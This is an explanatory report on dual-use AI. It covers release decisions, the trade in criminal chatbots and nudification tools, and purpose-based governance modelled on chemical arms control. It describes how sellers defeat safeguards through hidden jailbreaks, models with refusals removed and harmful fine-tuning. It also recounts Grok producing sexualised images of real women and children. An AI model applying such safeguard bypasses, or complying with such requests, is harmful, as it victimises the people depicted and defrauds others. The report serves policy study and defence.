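# AI systems built for harm, and deciding which dual-use AI capabilities to release

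## Dual use, harmful purpose and the ways to release a model

AI systems contribute to deliberate harm in two ways. Some are designed for it, such as the chatbots that criminals sell to fraudsters for writing scam messages. Others are designed for a good purpose, but people can also use them to do harm. Google's Big Sleep, for example, is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision) that searches software for security flaws nobody has yet reported. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention a report that Big Sleep foiled a real attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. Their *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, also points out that flaw-finding tools can help attackers. Someone who learns of a flaw from such a search can use the result to write either a patch or an attack.

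The chatbot is a malicious-purpose system, an AI system made, adapted or sold mainly for harmful or criminal use. A government loses little by stopping its sale. The flaw-finder is built on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, most of them legitimate. Its ability to find flaws is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Releasing the flaw-finder helps attackers as well as defenders, but holding it back keeps it from both. Scientists were arguing about this problem, known as the dual-use dilemma, long before language models existed.

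### The dilemma in physics and biology

Physicists faced the dual-use problem first. When Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, he urged colleagues to keep such results secret, but others made similar discoveries and published them, as Selgelid recounts in *Governance of dual-use research* (2009). Governments have commonly censored nuclear science since then. Biology stayed open, though many people questioned that openness after an Australian team published a study of mousepox in 2001. The researchers had added one gene to the virus, hoping to sterilise mice and so control plagues of them. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. People worried that the same technique might work on smallpox, against which vaccination is the only defence.

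The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, applied the term "dual use" to biological techniques that could serve medicine or bioterrorism. In arms control, the term had meant civilian technology with military applications. The council wanted biosafety committees at some 400 American institutions to review seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that makes an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective. It left decisions about publication to scientists and asked for a national advisory board. The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year.

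The board's hardest case came in late 2011, with two draft papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though this figure is disputed because it leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor. It did not spread between humans, but two teams had altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 board members voted to have the journals *Science* and *Nature* remove key details, which would go only to researchers who needed them. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals agreed, and 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments that ended up lasting a year.

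The board then changed its mind, and in March 2012 it voted on revised versions of the papers, unanimously for publishing one in full and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It did so partly because the research now looked less dangerous. But Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take the job. The board's middle way between publishing and suppressing had failed partly because there was no one to run it, which is directly relevant to AI.

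American policy then moved the review earlier, since a finished manuscript is almost impossible to contain. From 2012, federal agencies had to screen research proposals involving any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2013 framework for H5N1 work added what Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under it, the government should not fund the making of a virus that natural evolution could not produce, because the research would create the danger it was supposed to help counter. These rules and their successors up to 2024 cover only research that the government pays for. An AI rule with the same limit would miss most leading models, which private companies build with their own money.

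### Whose purpose counts

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, distinguish the original users of research, who use it as its makers intended, from secondary users, who use it for something else. The researcher typically intends only good and faces a dilemma because other people may use the work to do harm. Research whose ultimate purpose is to stockpile or use biological weapons presents no such dilemma, and Miller and Selgelid treat it as simply impermissible. The fraudsters' chatbot belongs with the weapons research because its intended users are the ones who do the harm.

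Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, argues that knowledge with both good and bad uses raises a dual-use problem only if the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether one may go ahead. Word processors can help fraudsters, for example, but that risk is too low to raise doubts about selling them.

For cases above that threshold, Miller and Selgelid describe a crude measure of danger, which multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. One then weighs that danger against the intended benefits. They are wary of this formula because nobody could realistically have predicted the mousepox result, terrorists adapt to whatever defenders do, and a sum of harms and benefits leaves out rights such as freedom of inquiry. They value that freedom highly but think the right to life can override it. They would mainly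 restrict findings that someone could apply directly to cause harm, rather than those that would first need significant further research.

Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox researchers, objected that censorship came too late because the published literature already contained plenty of dangerous information. This has since become a standard argument about AI. Miller and Selgelid reply that a book that gathers these facts and explains how to use them in weapons differs from the same facts scattered across many papers. A capable language model can do much of what such a book would do, and it can also answer follow-up questions. A model may therefore add to the danger even when the information is already public.

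It is also unclear who should judge whether dual-use work is safe to release. The mousepox team could not assess the risk of their own paper, because information about who might get hold of smallpox was classified. Scientists also have a career interest in publishing. Selgelid argues that officials lean towards security and may not recognise a discovery's scientific value. AI developers are in much the same position as scientists, except that they earn money from release.

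### What there is to release

A journal can publish a paper, cut it or refuse it. A model offers more choices, because people can use one without possessing it.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes what a finished model does, for example so that it can handle medical notes. It takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. A safeguard is any measure to keep a model from being used for harm, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or checking who holds an account. A safety classifier is a safeguard that uses a separate AI system to detect risky requests or answers and block or reroute them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

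Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A classifier runs alongside the model, so a person running a private copy can leave it out. Both safeguards hold up better when the model stays on the developer's servers, though users can still try jailbreaks.

### Five forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later authors divide the range slightly differently. Five forms of access matter most for misuse.

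| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | All use, by its own staff | Everything | The whole model |
| Vetted partners, on hosted access | Partners' requests, within agreed terms | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | One partner's access, or everyone's |
| Hosted access for all | Requests and answers on its servers | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | Any account, or the whole service |
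| Downloadable weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Later versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page, but no existing copy |
| Weights, data and code | Nothing on other people's machines | Later versions, which users may ignore | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

If a developer only uses a model internally, outsiders can't use it for good or harm, but this is safe only as long as the weights remain secure. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

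Releasing a model only to vetted partners is the AI counterpart of the redaction plan for the H5N1 papers. The arrangement is called trusted access when partners get capabilities that the public does not. Unlike the biosecurity board, a developer has the means to run it, because the model stays on a server and the developer can control which accounts work. Toby Shevlane named the general idea "structured access" in 2022. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as offering a model's capabilities through an interface that the developer controls, which lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. A developer can also give partners the weights themselves, but it then loses most of that control and relies on every partner to keep the weights secure.

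With hosted access for all, anyone can sign up to use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can still fix a weakness for every user at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which creates another way around the safeguards, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights.

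Publishing a model's weights is a big step because anyone can then download the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such open-weight models come with "no undo button". Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Licences that forbid certain uses are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes in breach of their licence. The developer's loss of control also has benefits. Researchers can study the model or adapt it to a language the developer neglected. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone, but the same privacy lets criminals use it unobserved.

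Full publication releases the training data and code as well as the weights, which is roughly what "open source" means in ordinary software. Most models called open source are only open-weight. The data and code help others check and reproduce the work. They probably add less to misuse than the weights do, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

A developer can move down this table at any time but cannot move back up once the weights are out. This is a reason to start near the top when the risks are uncertain, but it does not determine how long to stay there. The form of release alone also does not determine who ends up using a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that a simple interface can put either an open-weight or a closed model within reach of malicious people with few computer skills.

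### GPT-2, a release in stages

The best-known early attempt to act on these worries was OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2, a model that now looks weak. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The main fear was cheap, convincing disinformation. OpenAI also withheld the training code and the full dataset, but it released a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, or weights, compared with 1,558 million in the full model.

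Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. In August OpenAI said that misuse of the version it had just released, or findings from the research partners studying the model, could still change the plan. Releasing the model in stages therefore gave the company a chance to stop at each one.

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, other people were trying to rebuild it. Several succeeded in whole or in part, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and planned to publish it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could copy such models without any release.

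It is hard to learn much from that outcome, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as the output of such models grew more reliable. The digital-rights group EFF had a different complaint, that the company hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, builds on the idea of staged release by proposing that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because outside auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

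### The questions, in order

A release decision has to answer four questions, and an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the system built for harm? If it is, there is no legitimate use to protect, and the problem becomes how to stop it.
2. What could the model do in the wrong hands? For a hosted model the test can include its safeguards. If the weights may go out, it has to assume that someone will remove them.
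3. What would release add to the harm that would happen anyway? This addition is the marginal risk. NTIA measures it against closed models, other technologies and the weights already in circulation, and warns that an equally unsafe model on the market does not make it wise to distribute another.
4. Which form of release keeps enough of the benefit at an acceptable risk, and what evidence would justify opening the model further or, while that is still possible, closing it?

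## How malicious AI services are built and sold

When researchers can identify the model behind a malicious-purpose system, it is usually a general-purpose model built by someone else. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, and sellers can avoid that expense in three ways. They can resell a commercial hosted model under a new name and add a hidden jailbreak to each customer's request. They can run an uncensored model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Or they can fine-tune an open-weight model for a harmful task, such as making fake nude images of a particular woman.

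If a seller's service runs on a hosted model, the model's developer can interrupt the business by cutting off the seller's access. The developer can't do this if the seller has downloaded the model. Buyers often can't tell which kind of model they are getting, and some pay and receive nothing.

### Criminal chatbots in 2023 and 2024

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade in malicious AI services. "Malla" is short for malicious LLM applications, where LLM means large language model. The researchers collected 13,353 listings about language models from nine underground markets and forums, from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these listings advertised a malicious service, and they covered 14 services from 11 sellers. The sellers advertised malicious code from all 14 services and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords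 or money, from ten of them.

The researchers then tried to obtain the services, asking first for a free sample and offering to pay if there was none. They got nine. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked how well the product worked, and refused to sell it.

The researchers also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a custom chatbot. This count is less reliable than the count of paid services. A keyword search returned 749 chatbots, and a classifier for "not safe for work" text flagged 571 of them. The researchers then counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave a usable answer to a harmful request in at least one of three attempts, a standard that a jailbroken chatbot published for fun could meet.

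The researchers identified the underlying models by reading source code where they had it and watching network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise which model had written the answers. Of the seven paid services whose model they could name, six ran on OpenAI's hosted models and one on an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. Of the free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and all but two of the rest used GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Most criminal AI services in 2023 therefore added little to a mainstream model. Their output could also closely resemble that of jailbreaks that were already public, so some customers probably paid for something they could have got for free.

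Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month, half the price of a conventional computer worm on sale in underground forums. The researchers found that two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT received $28,325 between July and September 2023. These payments are evidence of demand but not of a working product, because WormGPT was one of the services that took the researchers' money and delivered nothing.

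The services that did arrive were mediocre. When the researchers requested malicious code, two-thirds of the answers from EscapeGPT, the best of the nine, compiled (meaning that a computer could turn them into a running program), compared with 5% from XXXGPT. Higher prices did not reliably buy better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at everything. The researchers also requested programs to attack two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw.

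The services' phishing emails were not very convincing. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Participants could not see sender addresses, which normally help people spot phishing, and they also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails. The researchers also compared the services' output with collections of real malware and phishing and found no match. That comparison could only detect near-copies, so it is weak evidence that nobody used the services.

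These results are all for models from 2023 or earlier. A seller who wraps a current model gets far better code with no extra effort, so the low scores are a poor guide to what these services can do now.

### WormGPT's successors, and sellers with no product

WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on malware and phishing templates, then closed the project within months because of the publicity. Other sellers took over the name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined one successor, WormGPT 4, in late 2025. It went on sale that September for $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Unit 42 also examined KawaiiGPT, a free tool whose creator reported just over 500 registered users.

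Both tools wrote ransom notes and simple attack scripts on request. Unit 42 calls such tools "a new baseline for digital risk", although in its captions it describes the scripts as "rudimentary" and "basic". Its evidence that criminals use the tools is mostly user and subscriber numbers, but a subscriber might be a curious teenager or another security researcher rather than a criminal. Unit 42's parent company sells security assessments and help after attacks, and the article advertises both, so the company has a commercial interest in readers believing the threat is large.

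It is unclear which models WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT run on. WormGPT 4's developers neither confirm nor deny using a jailbroken model. KawaiiGPT's creator says the tool is custom-built, but Unit 42 could not verify this. Original models are unlikely, though, given the money involved. If all 571 subscribers had bought lifetime access to WormGPT 4, the seller would have taken in about $126,000, far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

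Other sellers are scammers with no product. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, tried to buy FraudGPT in 2025. After long negotiation, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to get past the login page. Several buyers said they had lost money to the same seller. Cisco sells security products, but this finding is easier to trust than a warning would be because the company gains little from reporting that a famous criminal tool does not exist.

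According to Cisco Talos, many criminals have turned to mainstream models because the specialised products are often scams and the better uncensored models need powerful computers, though it gives no figures. It says criminals want much the same help as everyone else, with programming, writing and research. On one hacking forum, for example, users discussed having a model summarise the results of a network scan. A criminal who needs only an ordinary script or a polite email may not need a jailbreak, and the model's developer may have trouble noticing anything wrong.

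People who have the hardware to run uncensored models can easily find them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports "thousands" of them on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. These rough counts are weak evidence of how much crime involves these models, because one person can upload several versions of the same model, and people also want uncensored models for purposes such as role-play. Some appeal to both legitimate users and criminals. The makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, for instance, market it to security teams as an uncensored model for attack and defence, but Cisco Talos found it popular among criminals too.

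### Nudification as a consumer business

WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT have hundreds of followers, but nudification tools, which make fake intimate images of real people, reach far more people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that turn a customer's uploaded photograph of someone into a sexualised image or video. The sites drew about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023, the analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month across 34 providers.

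The market has probably grown since then, but the two counts don't measure quite the same thing because the newer one includes face-swapping and image-editing sites that lack safeguards, as well as sites that openly advertise undressing. A person who uses three of the sites probably counts as three visitors.

The seller of a nudification tool typically starts with an open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and adds a website, a way to pay and a lot of advertising. The model can already draw naked bodies because it was trained on enormous numbers of images from the web. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies involved, lists widely used image collections in which researchers have found pornography and intimate images that people never agreed to share. The customer needs no technical skill, only a photograph and a few minutes. *@Grok Put Her in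 a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises a study of 20 popular sites, in which researchers found that many target women and also offer to show the person in sexual positions.

The first few images are usually free. After that, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, customers typically pay 10 to 50 cents per image or $10 to $20 a month. Some sites show Visa or Mastercard logos, but when the researchers followed payments on 28 sites, they found that card payments went through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for banks to see what customers are buying. At least four of the sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with over a million monthly visitors used a public Google form to recruit people to take payments through their personal accounts, and promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

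Sellers promote these tools with common online marketing methods. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's 2026 report for Graphika, describes a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 times to promote a single tool. Marketers also planted advertisements on the websites of universities and US state agencies, because search engines treat those addresses as trustworthy. Indicator's reporters found more than 25,000 nudification advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2025 (*Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*). Other sellers hide what they sell. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes explicit generators disguised as services for pet portraits, language lessons and fitness.

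### What the trade earns

Nobody outside the AI nudifier business knows its income. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos estimated in July 2025 that the business was worth up to $36 million a year. One prominent service claims that its affiliates, who earn a commission for bringing in customers, have made $2.6 million. Patane could not verify this, and the service has a reason to exaggerate because it uses the claim to recruit more affiliates.

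The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) gives a much larger figure. Investigators set up app-store accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and tested the apps that came up in searches, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They found 135 apps that could undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a sexual video. Those apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

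The $3.9 billion is income from everything that the apps sell, not only nudification. The investigators searched for terms such as "AI photo editor" and "face swap" as well as "undress", so much of the money presumably came from people editing ordinary photographs. The investigation is better evidence about access, because the test accounts could download dozens of these apps even with parental controls switched on.

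### People who make the images themselves

Some people don't use commercial tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes internet forums where users share paid apps and Telegram bots for people without technical skill, as well as versions of open image models trained to produce better nudes. These models are the clearest case of fine-tuning for a harmful task.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 fake explicit images and videos on the anonymous forum 4chan. Stable Diffusion models had produced 42.7% of the images, and Wan, an open-weight video model, had produced 66.5% of the videos. The people who made the images and videos relied on thousands of shared fine-tuned models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to reproduce a real person's likeness. Making such a model takes only a few photographs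 of the person. These models can also make innocent pictures, so not all of the 35,000 are part of this trade.

A general chatbot has caused the same harm on a similar scale. Users of X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs women had posted and remove their clothes. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made three million sexualised images in January 2026, including 23,000 of children. Grok's developer, xAI, limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added further safeguards five days later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok then appeared to stop complying with these requests, though people still posted more than 15,000 of them in March. Patane also saw Grok reply with links when users asked which nudification service to use.

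### The people in the pictures

The victims are mostly women and girls, and many are not famous. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the people in their 4chan sample were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. They see this as a shift towards targets from the users' own social circles. Part of the difference may come from the sources, since the earlier researchers studied dedicated nudification platforms and collections of AI models, where celebrities are the expected targets.

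Surveys also suggest that many children are affected. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by Thorn, a child-protection group, in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with fake nudes, and a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries.

Politicians are easier to study, because researchers can start from a complete list of names. In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photographs. An EU ban on nudification apps was due to start about two months later, according to Euronews (2026). *Targeted and Ignored* reports that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women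 in the parliament.

The words "associated with" cover a lot, as the breakdown shows. The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 50.

| What the search found | Members |
| --- | --- |
| A manipulated sexual image that was online at the time | 8 |
| A "gateway" page, with the member's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| An active page in the member's name, source pictures or a request for images | 11 |
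| A search result whose content nobody could find any more, or which may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a website that had since lost its domain, for instance to the police | 26 |

All eight members with a live image were women, which is about one in 35 of the women in the parliament, rather than one in six. The gateway pages are serious because they give any visitor both the photograph and the tool. But they do not prove that anyone has made an image, and some of the old search results may come from websites that use politicians' names to attract traffic. The researchers could find only what Google had indexed on those 200 sites, so they could not see images that people made on their own computers and shared privately.

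In an earlier search covering 5,872 members of national parliaments, Shultz found 138 women and nine men on the websites, or one woman in 14 and one man in 500. As a check, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names and got only seven hits, all for real adult performers who happened to have those names. This suggests that the websites target politicians, although the totals depend on how carefully the researchers excluded similar coincidences among real members. Such errors would not easily explain the large difference between women and men.

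### What follows if general models lie underneath

There is good evidence that most malicious chatbots of 2023 and most malicious image tools were derived from general-purpose systems. The evidence is weaker for WormGPT 4 and its rivals because their sellers do not disclose what they are built on, though their prices suggest the same origin.

If this is true, the developers of hosted models can sometimes end a criminal service without finding the seller. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. Three of the others, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped because OpenAI had retired the two old models they relied on. The effect on the trade was small, since new services were already appearing by June and a seller who loses one model can move to another. Still, each move takes the seller some effort, and xAI's changes to Grok show that a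 developer can act quickly when it wants to.

No developer can do the same for open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or Wan. The people who release an open-weight image model therefore determine, intentionally or not, what nudification sellers can offer for years afterwards.

Malicious services also improve whenever general models do, even if their sellers do no research. Testing today's criminal chatbots therefore reveals little about what next year's will be able to do, and it is more informative to test the general models that sellers could obtain.

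Closing down finished tools, for example by removing them from app stores, would probably reduce nudification more than cybercrime. A competent hacker who loses WormGPT 4 can use a mainstream model or download an uncensored one, but a 13-year-old who loses a nudification app is much less likely to set up an image model at home. This is a plausible guess rather than an established finding.

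## Deciding whether a system has a malicious purpose

Most malicious-purpose systems are general-purpose models with something added, so the underlying technology rarely shows what a system is for. DeepNude, a program that appeared in 2019, replaced the clothes in a photograph of a woman with a naked body. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that its core was based on pix2pix, a general method from the University of California, Berkeley, for converting images. Pix2pix has many innocent uses, so judging DeepNude requires looking at what its maker did with the method.

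Six kinds of evidence help with this, and all of them can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker's stated aim | What the maker wants people to believe, which may be true | A disclaimer costs nothing to write, and a criminal seller's boasts may be false too |
| Training data and objective | What the maker wanted the model to be good at | People who build hate-speech filters also need hate speech to train on |
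| Features and default settings | What the system does for a user who changes nothing | Some features that help attackers also help people who test defences |
| Marketing and customers | Who the seller expects to pay, and for what | Some sellers disguise nudification tools as pet-portrait apps, while honest security firms openly advertise attack tools |
| Share of actual use that is harmful | What happens in practice | Nobody can count private use, and investigators hear more from victims than from satisfied customers |
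| Safeguards removed or never added | Whether the maker wanted the system to answer requests that others refuse | Refusals also block legitimate work, and a small research team may never have added any |

The share of a system's use that is harmful is weaker evidence of its purpose than it seems. People made many sexualised images with Grok, for example, but it is still a general chatbot. A high share does matter if the maker learns of it and carries on as before.

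Websites that host models have to make these judgements all the time. According to Gorwa and Veale, a host could judge a model by the use its developer intended, by misuse the host has learned of, or by the uses that the model's abilities make likely. These approaches resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (being liable for harm whatever one meant or knew). A host can often infer the intended use from the model's title and description, which makes it the easiest of the three to check but also the easiest to fake.

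GitHub, a site for sharing software, has hosted two image tools that illustrate this. One, deepfakes_faceswap, puts a face from one video onto a person in another. Its makers wrote that it "is not for creating inappropriate content", but some contributors worked on it from anonymous second accounts. Programmers on GitHub normally want credit for popular projects, so this suggests that the contributors knew how people would use the tool. But people can also use it for jokes and political satire, and GitHub left it up, though for a while only logged-in users could see it. The other tool, DeepNude, could only make fake nudes, and only from pictures of women. GitHub quickly removed copies of it, though Gorwa and Veale could still find some there in 2023.

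The best evidence about a system's purpose is whatever its maker could not have faked without giving something up. Turning away customers or leaving out a popular feature loses money, so a maker who does either is more believable than one who only adds a disclaimer, which anyone can do in a minute.

### The general purpose criterion

Chemists have had this problem for much longer. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but is also a choking agent. A treaty banning every chemical with a harmful use would shut down much of industry, while a ban limited to a list of poisons would not cover new ones.

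The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids both problems by judging a chemical by its purpose. Article II counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

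The criterion covers chemicals that the treaty's drafters had never heard of, because a chemical does not have to be on a list to count as a weapon. The same substance can also be legal for one use and illegal for another. Police may use tear gas on rioters, for example, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

Because of the conditions on type and quantity, which the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the "principle of consistency", inspectors do not have to rely on a holder's stated intentions. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks might be able to explain a few grams of nerve agent, but not a tonne.

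The treaty has a different test for munitions and devices. These count as chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, whatever their current owner intends. The treaty thus applies a purpose test to things with many uses and a design test to things with only one. A general-purpose model is more like a toxic chemical, while DeepNude is more like a munition. Export rules for software also use both tests. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they can cover software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, as well as unlisted items because of their end use or end user.

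### How far it carries over to software

The test of intended purpose also applies to software, but a verdict on a model covers only one holder and one way of distributing it. A drum of chlorine passes from the seller to one buyer, whereas a published model stays with its publisher and is copied by everyone who downloads it. Each holder may have a different purpose. If a fraudster repackages a university's model, for example, the fraudster's product is a malicious-purpose system, but the university's model still isn't.

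Quantity is a less useful criterion for AI models than for poisons. A tonne of poison is more dangerous than a gram and harder to hide, but a single copy of a model can serve one person or a million. The closest substitutes are the number of people with access, the number of requests they can make and the amount of detail in the answers. A developer can measure these only on a hosted model.

Software is also harder to inspect. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention rests on the assumption that controlling toxins, their ingredients and production sites is enough, and that AI shifts the risk to algorithms, data and models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of the OPCW's scientific advisers, says that tools for legitimate chemistry could reduce the expertise and time needed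 to design toxic chemicals. It recommends that the OPCW develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with governments, which suggests that inspectors don't yet have good ones.

The principle of consistency is probably the most useful part of the criterion for AI. One can ask whether the way someone built and released a system fits its stated purpose. For instance, if a maker says a model is for researchers, one can check whether they gave it to researchers or to everybody. Asking whether a system fits its stated purpose helps with all four cases below.

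### A drug-design model with its goal reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, had a program that proposed new molecules, guided by predictions of what they would do in the body. It normally rewarded a molecule for acting on a disease target and penalised it for being toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. In the resulting paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) admit that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them.

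Urbina's team changed the program's scoring to reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours on the company's server, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that nobody made or tested any of these molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that the molecules it suggested would work. In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the alarm "unreasonable", partly because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents.

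Apart from the altered program's objective, the evidence suggests that it was not a malicious-purpose system, although the objective alone would clearly make it one. The team said it wanted to warn people, and it acted accordingly. It had no customers, did not release the program and withheld details of the method. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details.

Whether the system counts as malicious depends on how it is distributed. The same program would be very hard to defend if it were on a public website and rewarded toxicity by default. Even so, some people would have a good reason to run it. The OPCW's advisers think AI modelling tools could help the organisation anticipate unfamiliar chemical threats, which is a protective purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

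The number of molecules is more questionable, because a few hundred might have made the point as well as 40,000, and a stored list that long is a liability if someone steals it. A team with a good purpose can still be unwise to do the work. Ekins has since asked whether the publication should "have even happened", and now advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start.

### GPT-4chan

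Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on a dataset of over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. He then ran bots that posed as humans and used the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board over a few days. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it online.

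Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher, described GPT-4chan as "explicitly designed to produce harmful content". Kilcher, its designer, objected and said that the model was more truthful than GPT-3 on standard tests. Andrey Kurenkov shows in The Gradient (2022) that this defence is weak, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test. GPT-4chan most likely scored slightly better because it had lost some common misconceptions and was answering more randomly.

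Kilcher's better argument was that researchers could use the model to study hate speech. This is true, and other teams had already trained models to generate hate speech so that filters could learn to detect it. But none of the four examples that Kurenkov lists involved releasing the model. Kilcher could have asked interested researchers to email him, as he did for the records of his bots' conversations. In his favour, he had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but its feature for restricting access was not ready. His documentation also warned of offensive output and strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits, though he had already deployed it on 4chan by the time he published this advice.

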